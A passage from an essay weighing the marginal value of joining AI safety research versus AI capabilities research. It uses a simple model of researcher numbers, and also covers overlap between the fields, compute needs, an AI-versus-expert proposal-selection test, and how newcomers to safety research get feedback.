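Under these models, one more person may make a larger proportional difference in safety than in capabilities, if fewer people work on safety. Suppose there are 1,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, with a λ of 0.4 in both fields. A new safety researcher would speed up safety research by 0.4%. A new capabilities researcher would speed up capabilities research by 0.04%, leaving the safety field with about 0.04% less time. On these assumptions, joining safety helps ten times as much as joining capabilities hurts. But faster safety research is only useful if it addresses real dangers and companies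 act on it.

Safety and capabilities work also overlap. Direct preference optimisation, for example, can make a model refuse harmful requests, but it also makes the model a better product. A safety researcher at a frontier company might also speed up capabilities, and should subtract that effect when estimating what the job achieves.

Safety researchers may need fewer chips. The six who answered the informal poll expected little benefit from ten times as much computation, so a shortage of chips probably would not stop another person from contributing. Agents may also be less able to replace them. In the test by Baig and colleagues, the best AI model matched researchers' choice of proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experts, and most models did no better than chance. Safety research often lacks a clear measure of success, so neither agents nor people can simply try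 hundreds of changes and keep the ones that work.

Without a clear measure, newcomers also struggle to learn whether they are any good. A capabilities researcher can see whether the loss fell, while a safety researcher may have to rely on colleagues, who often disagree about which projects are promising. One person's encouragement or rejection is therefore weak evidence about whether to stay in the field. Newcomers would learn more if several experienced researchers judged the same proposal separately and then discussed where they disagreed.
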